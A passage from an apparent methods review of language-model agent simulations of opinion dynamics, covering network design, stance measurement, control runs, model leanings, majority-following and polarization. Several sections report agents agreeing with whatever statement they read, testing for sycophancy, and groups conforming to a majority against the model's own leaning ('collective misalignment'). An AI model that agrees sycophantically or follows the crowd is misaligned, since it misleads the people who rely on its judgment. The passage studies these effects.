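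**Ties.** If the network stays fixed, neighbors can become more alike only by changing their opinions. If agents can replace their neighbors, they can also sort themselves into like-minded groups without changing any opinions. In the rule-based model in *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026), rewiring the network was enough to segregate the agents. In *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), the code rebuilt all ties at every step by linking each agent to those with the most similar expressed opinions, a rule that by itself creates most of the echo chamber. Three kinds of starting network led to no detectable difference in polarization, because the rule overwrote them at the first step.

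**Speakers and listeners.** In a pairwise design, one agent hears one other agent at a time. In a broadcast design, each agent reads all its neighbors at once, so it also sees how many of them hold each view and may follow the majority regardless of its arguments. The same number of steps or rounds can also mean very different amounts of exposure in different studies. If ten agents meet in pairs for 100 steps, each agent listens about ten times. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, 30 agents each read the opinions of four others in every one of 33 rounds, for a total of 132 readings per agent.

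**Messages.** Some designs send agents the speaker's full text, while others send only a summary such as "five neighbors agree and two disagree." Agents that receive only a summary can conform to one another but cannot pass on an argument. Designs also differ in whether an agent has a private opinion separate from its public one. In Nasim and Fay's simulation, one text of at most 80 tokens (roughly 60 words) serves as both, so an agent cannot go along with its neighbors in public while privately disagreeing. A study of a persecuted sect or a one-party state would need separate private and public texts.

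**Memory.** An agent can keep a full record of its exchanges or a summary that its own model rewrites during the run. A full record grows until it leaves little room for the persona, and Geng and colleagues found that a long context can by itself change a model's answers. A summary stays short, but what it omits depends on the model. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues compared the two and found that final stances were slightly more spread out with summaries in all six conditions. Other researchers give agents almost no memory. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) emptied every agent's inbox at the start of each round, which makes the run easier to describe with an equation but rules out grudges, loyalty and slow persuasion.

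**Timing.** Updating all agents at once can create oscillations that have nothing to do with their beliefs. Suppose two agents hold opposite views and each finds the other's argument convincing. If both update at once, they swap views, and they may keep swapping in every later round. If one updates first, it joins the other and the disagreement ends. Simultaneous updating is popular because the model calls can run in parallel. As a check worth copying, El and colleagues also ran a version in which agents reconsidered at random times, and they got similar results.

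### An equation model rebuilt with language-model agents

*Filter bubbles in an agent-based model where agents update their worldviews* (Lorenz and Gunes, 2025) shows how a language model can perform one step of an existing simulation. It builds on a 2019 model of filter bubbles, where people mostly encounter information that suits them.

In the original model, each individual has a position on a map with two axes, both running from −1 to +1. They can remember up to twenty pieces of information, which have positions on the same map. At every step, everyone sees the same new piece of information. An individual accepts it only if it lies within 0.3 of their own position, then moves to the average position of everything they remember. When their memory is full, they forget one piece at random. The researcher can also switch on social posting, in which each individual sends one remembered piece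 to their friends (twenty on average).

When the individuals can post, they form pronounced bubbles, even though posting doesn't filter anything. Without posting, they form loose clusters that still share some information. The bubbles form because when a few individuals are close together by chance, the information around them circulates more and draws others in. A new piece of information that could have bridged two clusters competes with about twenty reposts of old ones.

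Lorenz and Gunes replace the map with sentences, many of them adapted from the European Social Survey, such as "European unification should go further." A worldview is a list of these sentences. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Every agent receives one new statement.
2. Every agent posts one statement from its list to its followers.
3. For each statement received, a language model decides whether someone with the agent's worldview would agree with it. If so, the code adds it to the list.
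4. If the list is too long, the agent forgets a statement.

The language model's associations between opinions replace the tolerance of 0.3. The map positions are gone too, so Lorenz and Gunes propose detecting bubbles from the network of agents and statements, for instance by checking how cleanly it divides into clusters. The simulation requires many model calls. With 100 agents who have twenty friends each, one step takes 100 calls for new statements and 2,000 for reposts.

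The published work includes the design and a trial prompt but no simulation results. In the trial, GPT-4o received a center-left worldview, accepted a new statement and removed "Women should be protected by men," which fit least with the others. The instructions allowed 20 statements, but the list held 25 and the model removed only one, so the code has to enforce the limit.

If agents always forget the item that least fits the rest, their worldviews become more uniform even when nobody posts anything. This selective forgetting is a second cause of bubbles that the original model lacked. To test the original explanation, researchers should start with random forgetting and add selective forgetting as a separate experiment.

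### Reading a stance from text

The agents produce sentences, so researchers must convert these into numbers before they can apply the measures of group change. They can do this in several ways, each of which can mislead.

The most direct way to measure change is self-report, in which the researcher asks the agent to place itself on a scale. This takes little effort, but the question can affect the answer. If the agent's earlier ratings stay in its memory, it may repeat them to be consistent, and asking for a number may lead it to take a position it would not otherwise have expressed. Asking outside the conversation, as Seckin and colleagues did, keeps the ratings out of its memory, but the agent may still write one thing to its neighbors and report another to the researcher.

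A separate classifier avoids this by scoring what the agent wrote. Nasim and Fay used a language model from a different family than the agents' and ran it only after the simulation had ended. They mixed two opinions of known stance into each batch of twenty, and if the classifier misread them, they repeated the batch or marked it as missing. A larger model from the classifier's family rescored 320 opinions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93. This shows consistency, but related models can make the same mistakes, and Nasim and Fay did not compare the scores with human judgments.

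Other studies did make that comparison. In *DEBATE* (2025), manual checks confirmed about 90% of the classifier's labels. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) compares automatic labels with annotated Reddit discussions and reports a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 for every model tested. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the study's three labels (in favor, against and impossible to tell) were equally common, a kappa of 0.6 would mean about one wrong label in four. Random errors of this size make agents with stable positions appear to change them. Errors biased in one direction are worse, since they can shift the group's measured average without any agent changing position.

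A third method is to ask for a yes-or-no vote several times and average the answers. El and colleagues sampled five votes per agent per round, counting yes as +1 and no as −1. The average can take only six values (−1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1), so even a completely undecided agent can never score 0. The larger problem is that repeated votes measure how consistently an agent picks a side, not how extreme its view is. An agent with a mild but settled opinion can score +1, just as someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose tea five times out of five.

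In El and colleagues' setup, the votes also affect the conversation. Each agent writes a message arguing for whichever side won its vote, whether the split was three to two or five to zero. This may hide the agent's doubts from its neighbors and make the group more certain than it would otherwise become.

With open-weight models, researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each answer instead of sampling answers. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* uses this method. The agent sees a statement and three numbered options: correct, incorrect or neither. Its belief in "correct" is the probability that the next token is 1, and its belief in "incorrect" is the probability that it is 2. All the remaining probability counts as "neither", including that of tokens that don't answer the question. A model that put most of its probability on a word that starts a sentence would therefore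 count as undecided. The options also always came in the same order, so a preference for the first option would look like belief that the statement is correct.

No method is best for every purpose, but storing the full text of every opinion is always sensible. Researchers can then rescore the text with another classifier, or give a sample to human readers, without rerunning the simulation.

### Measuring the group

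Suppose that ten agents have stances xᵢ on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favor). Three measures summarize the group:

- The mean, m = Σxᵢ / 10, shows which way the group leans.
- The sample standard deviation, s = √(Σ(xᵢ − m)² / 9), shows how spread out the stances are.
- Conviction, c = Σ(xᵢ/2)² / 10, shows how far the agents are from neutral on either side. Dividing each stance by 2 puts it on a scale from −1 to 1.

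If two agents stand at each of the five points, their stances add up to 0, so the mean is 0. The squares of the stances add up to 2 × (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 20. The standard deviation is √(20/9) = 1.49, and conviction is (20/4)/10 = 0.5. The table includes other groups.

| Stances of the ten agents | Mean | Standard deviation | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at each of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 | 0 | 1.49 | 0.5 |
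| Five at −2, five at +2 | 0 | 2.11 | 1 |
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All at +2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Five at −1, five at +1 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Six at 0, one at each of −2, −1, +1 and +2 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.25 |

The mean is 0 both when the group is polarized and when everyone is indifferent. El and colleagues introduced conviction to distinguish these cases, since it is 1 for polarization and 0 for indifference. Conviction is also 1 for a firm consensus at +2, but the mean can distinguish that from polarization. The standard deviation cannot distinguish indifference from firm consensus, because it is 0 for both.

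Conviction adds no information beyond the mean and the spread, because on the rescaled stances it equals the square of the mean plus the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). It only makes it easier to see whether a group whose mean is near 0 is divided or indifferent. In the last two rows, two mild camps and a mostly neutral group with four dissenters get identical values on all three measures, so a study should also report how many agents are at each point on the scale.

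The way the researcher reads stances also affects the measured conviction. If every agent were undecided and voted at random, averages of five votes would give an expected conviction of 0.2, because some agents would vote four to one or five to nothing by luck. A conviction of 0.2 in such a study may therefore reflect only chance.

Reporting only the mean can miss most of the change in a group's beliefs. Nasim and Fay ran groups of agents on eight claims, with no outside campaign to influence them. The mean rose on some claims and fell on others, by at most 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance fell on every claim, by between 29% and 45%, so the agents were becoming more alike even where the mean hardly moved. The size of the fall in variance was unrelated to how far the mean had moved.

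Unlike these measures, stance assortativity takes account of who talks to whom. It is the correlation between the stances at the two ends of each tie. It is 1 if agents are connected only to others with the same stance, about 0 if ties are unrelated to stance, and negative if agents mostly connect with opponents. In the polarized group of five agents at −2 and five at +2, there are 20 ties if every agent has four. If 16 ties are within the camps and 4 are between them, assortativity is (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6. With 10 of each, it is 0. The mean, standard deviation and conviction are the same in both cases. Assortativity is undefined if all agents hold the same stance, because there is no variation to correlate.

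Assortativity can rise without any agent changing its mind. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) held the stances of 100 agents fixed and measured assortativity among those who reposted or replied to one another. Showing each agent ten posts at a time instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Changing how often agents were active, or how much they remembered, made no significant difference. Since the stances were fixed, the larger feed must have affected only whom the agents engaged with. A researcher has to track both stances and ties to separate this kind of sorting from persuasion.

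### CoevolveSim: varying one factor at a time

Researchers can't tell from a single run which part of the setup produced the result. In a factorial design, they vary several factors in combination, so that some runs differ in only one. CoevolveSim, the simulation framework behind *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, is a good example to follow. It varies the agents' training, role labels and the network.

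Each run has 48 agents who judge one medical statement, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma," which is true. The agents first answer alone, then all update their answers simultaneously in each of ten rounds. In every round, each agent sees its neighbors' roles and how many of them agree, disagree or are unsure, but not their arguments. All the agents run on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The generalist is the standard version, and the 14 specialists are fine-tuned for areas such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics.

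| Scenario | Models | Role labels | Change in consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Generalist only | All "LLM" | −0.01 |
| II | Generalist only | Random | +0.03 to +0.04 |
| III | Generalist and specialists | Random | +0.17 to +0.19 |
| IV | Generalist and specialists | Matched to training | No detectable difference from III |

Consensus here means the share of agents who give the most common answer. The researchers ran each scenario with 20 statements on 32 networks. Half of these were random networks, and half were small-world networks, in which most ties are local but a few reach across the group. That makes 4 × 20 × 32 = 2,560 runs. (The July 2026 abstract of *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* gives 1,280, half as many as the current version.)

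Comparing scenarios I and II isolates the effect of role labels. The labels made agents change their beliefs about twice as much per round, but mostly back and forth. The researchers measured this pattern with directedness, the net change in an agent's belief divided by its total movement. An agent whose belief goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and back to 0.4 has moved 0.6 in total for a net change of 0.2, so its directedness is 0.33. Average directedness fell from 0.97 without distinct roles to between 0.46 and 0.49 with them. Consensus did not change significantly.

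That last result is weaker than it sounds, because all agents in scenario I ran the same model on the same prompt and so began in complete agreement, as did 65% of the groups in scenario II. Roles could hardly have raised consensus, but they could have broken it up, and they generally didn't. In a simulation of rival doctrines, giving each agent a different label may therefore make agents change their views more often without producing lasting disagreement.

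Comparing scenarios II and III isolates the effect of using different models, which was much larger. Groups of specialists started with an average consensus of only 0.70, so they had more room to rise, and they still ended below the generalists with random roles. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that specialists are better at reaching agreement. Different training gave the group real disagreements, and the exchanges resolved some of them. Some agents became consistently more influential than others, although these differences accounted for at most 6% of the variation in influence. The type of network changed the size of some effects but never their direction.

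The researchers also tested how much information they needed to predict the outcome. A simple statistical model, given only each agent's current answer and the overall share of each answer, closely reproduced how consensus developed in all four scenarios, without data on which agents were connected. In the mixed groups, knowing each agent's language model and role helped predict its final answer.

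No scenario gives the specialists a single shared label, so the effect of different training is known only for groups whose members also carry different labels. In addition, every statement has a correct answer that a medical model may have learned in training. An agent's move toward its neighbors' view could therefore be due to social influence or a return to the view the model already favored.

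## Separating social influence from the model's own leanings

If ten people start out divided and end up agreeing, some of them have probably persuaded the others. Ten language-model agents may instead end up agreeing because they all run on one model that already favored an answer, and they gradually stopped following their personas. Their answers are closer to repeated answers from one source than to ten independent ones, a problem that *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) sums up in its title.

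Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the final stances alone. They need control runs, in which they remove or change one part of the simulation to see what the model does without it.

### Four control runs

Suppose ten agents discuss the claim that global warming is a hoax. Their opinions start evenly spread between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree) and end near −1.3. The table lists four ways to check whether the agents caused this shift by persuading one another.

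| Control run | What the researcher changes | What points to the model's leaning |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Agents keep their personas but receive no messages | Their stances drift to the same place anyway |
| No interaction and no persona | The model answers the question several times without a role | Its answers match the group's final stance |
| Reversed wording | Agents discuss the opposite claim | The group's mean changes sign, or the group agrees with both claims |
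| Agreement at the start | All agents begin with the same stance | The group leaves that stance, although nobody began with another |

A model may favor one side of the question, or it may tend to agree with any statement. Comparing results from the original and reversed wordings separates these two leanings. Suppose the preference for a side moves the group's mean by p, and the tendency to agree moves it by a. The mean then ends at p + a with the original wording and at −p + a with the reversed wording. Half the difference between the two results is p, and half their sum is a. For example, final means of 1.2 and −0.4 give p = 0.8 and a = 0.4.

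A control in which agents receive no messages can't detect a leaning that affects only how they respond to messages, such as a tendency to accept arguments for one side more readily. Movement in a group that starts in agreement shows that a leaning exists, but not how much of the movement it caused, because one agent may drift away and then persuade the rest. Averaging with neighbors can never take agents outside the range of the opening stances, so researchers can also check whether agents leave that range, as some model families do in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026).

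### The pull toward the accurate answer

Chuang and colleagues ran most of these controls in a 2023 study of ten agents that wrote and read tweets. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date. They discussed 15 topics with known answers, from global warming to whether the sky is blue on a sunny day, for 100 steps each. Each topic had a true and a false wording, and both attributed the claim to a "Theory XYZ" to keep the phrasing similar across topics.

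The agents began with a mean stance of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. Under the false wording, they ended at a mean of −1.33 with a standard deviation of 0.60, having largely converged on rejecting the falsehoods. Under the true wording, they ended at a mean of +0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.66. By the arithmetic above, the group moved about 0.9 points toward the accurate side and about 0.4 points toward disagreement whichever wording was used. To check whether the program that scored the stances caused this asymmetry, Chuang and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings and found no systematic difference. They suspect that training taught the model to refute falsehoods more thoroughly than to endorse truths.

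The controls suggest that much of the change in opinion came from the model itself. Agents that never communicated also tended to drift toward the truth when the researchers asked for their opinion ten times. In another test, all ten agents began by firmly believing that global warming was a hoax. They ended at −1.3, although none had started on the other side.

The wording of the claim mattered even here. When all ten agents began by firmly rejecting the true claim that global warming was real, they moved only 0.8 points, from −2 to −1.2. They moved 3.3 points when they started from the same belief but had to defend a false statement. A researcher who had used only the true wording would have concluded that climate denial was fairly stable in these agents.

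### A division that had to be prompted

Chuang and colleagues then told the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's beliefs and discount what contradicts them. The weak instruction told agents to find supporting information more believable, and the strong one told them to dismiss contrary information completely. Under the false wording, the final standard deviation was 0.60 without the instruction, 0.87 with the weak version and 1.24 with the strong one.

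The confirmation-bias instruction mainly preserved differences that the researchers had written into the personas, rather than driving the agents apart. Every group started with a spread of 1.49. The strongly biased groups ended below that under the false wording and slightly above it, at 1.52, under the true wording. The model's leaning also persisted. Under the false wording, the mean still fell to −0.90, even though each agent was instructed to ignore whatever contradicted its opinion.

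An agent told to dismiss contrary evidence will mostly dismiss it, and a group of such agents will mostly stay divided. Because the researcher prompted the bias, this result can't show why people are biased or whether bias is what divides them. Classical models have the same limitation, since the modeler writes the bias into the formula, but they can still show what follows if people are biased to a given degree. To explain a real division this way, researchers would at least have to measure the bias in people and give the agents the same amount. They don't need that measurement to conclude that one sentence in a prompt can keep a group of AI agents from converging.

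*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that the same procedure led some newer models to consensus and others to lasting or growing division. Division still required personas with a firm commitment or identity, so the study shows that these models can maintain and deepen a split, but not that they create one. It covered only two economic policy questions, with three to five runs per condition. Even so, researchers can no longer safely assume that language-model agents converge unless told otherwise.

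### Agreeing that the ship is the same, and that it isn't

The GPT-3.5 study used only topics with a correct answer, so it provided little evidence about questions that have none, which include most of what religions and ideologies disagree about. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* used the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. The simulation, called LODAS, had 140 agents who met in pairs over 30 rounds, with stances from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Some groups discussed the statement that the ship was still the same, and others the statement that it was completely different. The researchers ran each version ten times with agents based on Mistral 7B and ten times with agents based on Llama 3 8B.

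Mistral agents came to agree with the statement that the ship was the same and, in separate runs, with the statement that it was different. A tendency to agree can explain both results, but a consistent view about the ship can't. Llama agents agreed that the ship was the same and mildly disagreed that it was different, as they would if the model favored one answer to the puzzle. The groups converged with both models, but apparently for different reasons, which a test with only one wording would not have shown.

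To rule out chance, the researchers built a null model, a version of the simulation in which agents change their stances at random, and found that stances stayed evenly spread. They also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whomever one is talking to. A sycophantic agent would accept arguments from both directions, but Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from opponents who favored the statement more than they did, and as few as 20% from opponents who favored it less. Llama agents leaned the same way, but less strongly. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), takes its title from this result.

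Another argument against sycophancy as the explanation is weaker. The researchers simulated agents that always accept their opponent's opinion. Most of these agents ended up strongly disagreeing with the statement, which never happened with the language models. But a rule that treats both ends of the scale alike can't favor one end if the agents start evenly spread, so the simulation must have started with a lopsided population or had some other asymmetry. The measured acceptance rates are better evidence.

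Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, ran a sharper test by setting the model's leaning against the majority. They divided 100 agents into two camps at opposite ends of the opinion scale and varied the size of the camps and the number of ties between them. When the camps were equal in size, Llama 3.2 agents moved toward agreement in most networks, while Gemma 3 agents stayed split about 50 to 50 in every network. When the researchers told each agent how its neighbors' opinions were distributed, the Gemma agents began to move too.

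The models also responded differently to this information when 90 agents strongly disagreed with the statement and only 10 strongly agreed. Llama groups ended up mostly agreeing in every network except the one that kept the two camps apart. Simply following the majority could not have produced this result, so the model's own leaning must have outweighed the majority's influence. In Gemma groups, the agreeing minority grew only when agents were connected almost entirely to the opposing camp. Most members of the majority then had neighbors who agreed with the statement, so Gemma agents were apparently following their neighbors.

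However, this study used only the statement that the ship was the same, so it can't separate a tendency to agree from a view about the ship. It also can't test agents who already agree with each other, because the code leaves both stances unchanged when they match.

### Dividing one shift among several causes

Control runs show that a leaning exists. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) combined the controls in a statistical model to estimate the leaning's size relative to social influence. In each discussion, two agents talked for five rounds about one of twelve statements, which ranged from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. For each of six language models, the researchers ran 25 discussions for every combination of starting stances and measured each stance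 with both the normal and the negated statement.

Write xᵢ for an agent's stance, between −2 and 2, and xⱼ for its partner's. The expected change in xᵢ over one round is the sum of four pulls:

- **Interaction**, α(xⱼ − xᵢ), toward the partner's stance.
- **Topic bias**, β(b − xᵢ), toward a position b that the model favors on this topic. With negated wording, b becomes −b.
- **Agreement bias**, γ(2 − xᵢ), toward full agreement with whatever the statement is.
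- **Anchoring bias**, δ(x₁(0) − xᵢ), toward the opening stance of the agent who spoke first. It applies only to the other agent. (The anchor in Friedkin and Johnsen's rule is different, because it is the agent's own starting stance.)

Each pull also fades by a factor of e^(−t/τ) after t rounds of conversation, so a larger τ means it fades more slowly.

Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.2, b = 1 and γ = 0.1, and an agent with a stance of −1 speaks first in the opening round. The table shows how the controls isolate each cause.

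| Situation | Interaction | Topic bias | Agreement bias | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner at +1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Partner also at −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Partner also at −1, negated statement | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the partner already agrees, the interaction pull disappears. If the statement is also negated, the model's favored position moves to −1, where the agent already is, so only the agreement bias remains. In practice, Brockers and colleagues had thousands of noisy changes to analyze, so they used Bayesian inference, which calculates how plausible each combination of strengths is given the data. They let the strengths vary by topic around an average for each language model.

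In all six models, topic bias explained more of the changes than any other single cause. It pulled agents toward positions close to the scientific consensus on factual questions and closer to neutral on matters of taste. Interaction was the next best explanation in most models. Agreement bias varied widely across models. It was about as strong as topic bias in Llama 3.1 8B, moderate in two versions of Mixtral, close to zero in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and negative in Qwen2.5 7B, whose agents tended to disagree with whatever they read. Anchoring bias predicted very little. Most of the movement happened within the first round or two.

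In GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models tested, the estimated effect of interaction tended to be larger than that of topic bias. But agents using these models also changed their stances least, so the effect of interaction was large mainly in comparison with very small biases. With Grok, the distance between the two agents hardly shrank. The result therefore doesn't show that more capable models are more easily influenced by other agents. The two models also differ from the others in training and in how their developers run them, so capability may not explain the result.

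Brockers and colleagues also tested whether topic bias comes from the model. They fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement. The position the agents drifted toward depended on the training messages. Agents fine-tuned to disagree strongly were drawn to a negative stance on the importance of climate change, but agents only prompted to disagree strongly were not, whether they ran on the original Mixtral or any other model in the comparison. Fine-tuning can thus align a model's leaning with the worldview a researcher wants an agent to hold, although the leaning then helps keep the agent in that worldview.

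Adding up four separate pulls assumes that they act independently. In the Ship of Theseus debates, Mistral's tendency to agree affected which arguments the agents accepted, so this leaning worked through social influence rather than separately from it. A model that adds the leaning to social influence can fit such data, but it can't predict what would happen if the agents received different messages.

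### Following the majority without any arguments

Agents can also influence one another without giving reasons, because their choices show which option is popular. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) isolates this effect. Its agents chose between two options of equal merit, so the model had little reason to favor either. The code repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the current choices of all the others and prompted it to choose again. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

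Let m be the share of agents who hold option A minus the share who hold option B, so a group split 60 to 40 has m = 0.2. In nearly all the models tested, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority. (It has nothing to do with the β for topic bias above.) With β = 0.5, an agent in the 60–40 group picks the popular option 55% of the time, so the majority shrinks. With β = 1 it does so about 60% of the time, which keeps the majority roughly where it is. With β = 3 it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

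Full agreement requires the majority to keep growing and agents to stop switching once everyone agrees. In a unanimous group, each agent switches with a probability of about e^(−2β). On average, fewer than one agent in a group of N therefore switches at a time if β is greater than (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

With 50 agents, groups based on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, and groups based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in none. The majority force generally weakened as groups grew, so most models had a maximum group size that could reach agreement within a reasonable time. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), which covered the study's publication in *Science Advances* in August 2026, reported that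 Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000 agents. The preprint infers this from Sonnet's majority force, which was still well above the threshold at that size. The time GPT-4 Turbo took to reach agreement with 1,000 agents comes from a single run. The limits were higher for models that scored better on a general knowledge test, so current models may well exceed them.

These groups reached consensus without arguments and with little or no leaning of their own, so their agreement came from social influence but not persuasion. If agents in a simulation of rival doctrines can see how many others hold each one, a doctrine may win only because it was slightly ahead early on. Researchers can test for this by hiding the counts, as in the runs where Gemma agents barely moved.

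### When the majority outweighs the leaning

On most real questions, models do lean one way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added a term h for the model's leaning toward option A:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

With β = 3 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 77% of the time. If 95% of the group holds B, m is −0.9 and the agent chooses A only 1.5% of the time. Its leaning toward A is unchanged, but the majority outweighs it, and such a group can remain at B for a very long time. The group can get stuck this way if h is below about 0.43 when β = 3, or below about 0.27 when β = 2.

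The researchers had groups of 50 agents based on Gemma 3 27B choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification." Groups that started evenly divided always moved toward self-identification. When 35 of the 50 agents started with biological sex, some runs ended at each opinion, and when 45 did, nearly all runs stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every run ended at renewable energy, whatever the starting majority. According to the formula, groups can get stuck on the opinion the model disfavors for more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma 3 27B. The formula correctly predicted which groups would get stuck in new runs that started with 95% of the agents holding the disfavored opinion.

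The result also depends on the group's history. Adding 35 agents who always chose biological sex moved a group of 50 to that opinion, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed the added agents. The agents had no memory of the episode, but its effect persisted through the current majority.

Another control is to start the simulation from several different majorities. If every run ends at the same opinion, the model's leaning probably decides the outcome, and if each run ends at the opinion its majority started with, conformity does. Many studies start with equal camps, so there is no majority to follow and even a weak leaning can tip the group. Such a study could make the model's leaning seem decisive when a modest starting majority would have overridden it.

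### Biases that appear only in groups

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed why subtracting the answer a model gives alone from the group's result can fail to correct for the model's leaning. Their agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents picked one of two words without consulting each other. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same word and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and never learned what the rest of the group was doing.

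An agent with a five-encounter memory has only 1,365 possible states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. They then simulated the game from these probabilities, which let them study groups far too large to run with live model calls. They used eleven pairs of words and four models: QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

Interaction sometimes magnified the models' individual preferences, sometimes produced a strong collective preference among agents that had none at the start, and sometimes reversed individual preferences. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models with nearly identical first choices could also converge on different words. With the pair "her" and "his", Phi and QwQ groups converged on "her", while Llama and GPT-4o groups converged on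 "his".

Agents that are equally likely to choose either of two words at first can still develop a preference, because they may return to one word more reliably after a success or abandon it less readily after a failure. Researchers don't see this difference when they question the model alone, because it then answers from an empty memory.

Group size determines how much such a difference matters. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African." The table shows how often groups that reached consensus chose "African."

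| Number of agents | Share settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

A few lucky matches can decide the game in a group of three, but in a group of 1,000 luck averages out, and the small difference in how agents respond to their memories almost always determines the winner. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to roughly 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A researcher who tested ten agents could therefore infer only a mild tendency toward a word that would win every time in a larger group.

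Larger groups became more predictable in the naming game but less able to agree in the majority-following experiments. Agents in the naming game knew only their own recent encounters, while those in the other experiments saw everyone's choice. Group size therefore has no single effect that a researcher could assume in advance. These findings are about AI agents that pick words for points, and they don't establish whether groups of people show the same reversals. But they are a reason for caution in any study that treats the final opinion of a simulated public as the opinion of its members.

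### Political drift has no fixed direction

Researchers who simulate political ideologies often expect their agents to drift left, and there is some evidence for this. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models from several families adopted the positions of left-leaning users more readily than those of right-leaning users in reconstructed Debate.org debates and controlled experiments. The pattern held across political topics and when the researchers varied users' stances independently of their politics. But it changed substantially when the researchers adapted the models with different political material, so it depends on training.

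The direction of the drift also varies between simulations. Agents drifted left in a polarization study with 1,000 agents, which the next section describes, and right in one of the studies that fit equations to agents' stances. Subtracting a standard "liberal bias" from every result would correct the first simulation but make the second worse. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* recommends that researchers treat the choice of model like the makeup of a survey sample, always reporting it and, if possible, repeating the study with other models.

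## Finding out why camps form and what breaks them up

Most of the groups described so far either moved toward agreement or stayed as divided as the researchers had made them. A group that starts near the middle and then splits is harder to explain. An early experiment, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), showed that agents based on models like ChatGPT can drift to extreme stances in an echo chamber, where they mostly encounter views like their own. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the agents decide whom to keep talking to, so any echo chamber had to form during the run.

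### From the middle to two camps

Each network had 1,000 agents, who discussed one issue: support for the Democratic or Republican Party, gun control, or a ban on abortion. The main runs used GPT-3.5, although the study appeared in *Nature Communications* only in October 2026. The agents had no biographies, only a stance on a five-point scale from left to right. At the start, 40% were neutral, 20% stood at each moderate position and 10% at each extreme, and each agent had about four contacts. Every time step had three stages:

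1. **Self-expression.** The agent writes a short message with reasons for its own stance.
2. **Communication.** The agent sees a contact's stance and reasons and decides whether to go on talking. If it declines, the code assigns it a random new partner. It then writes a message to persuade its partner.
3. **Opinion update.** The agent reads the messages it has received, picks one of the five stances and gives its reasons, which it carries into the next step.

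After about 40 steps, the share of neutral agents had fallen from 40% to 22.5% on the parties, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion. The other agents had gathered on two sides, and the left side was larger on all three issues.

In the 2025 preprint *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues), agents still split over abortion when 80% of them began neutral and none began with an extreme stance, although they took longer. They also split over immigration, but when they discussed whether the Earth is flat, all of them strongly rejected the idea within ten steps. The procedure therefore doesn't divide agents on every topic, though flat Earth is an easy test because the model already strongly favors one answer.

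Piao and colleagues number the stances from −2 to 2 and define the level of polarization as the average distance from neutral:

s = Σₖ |k| fₖ

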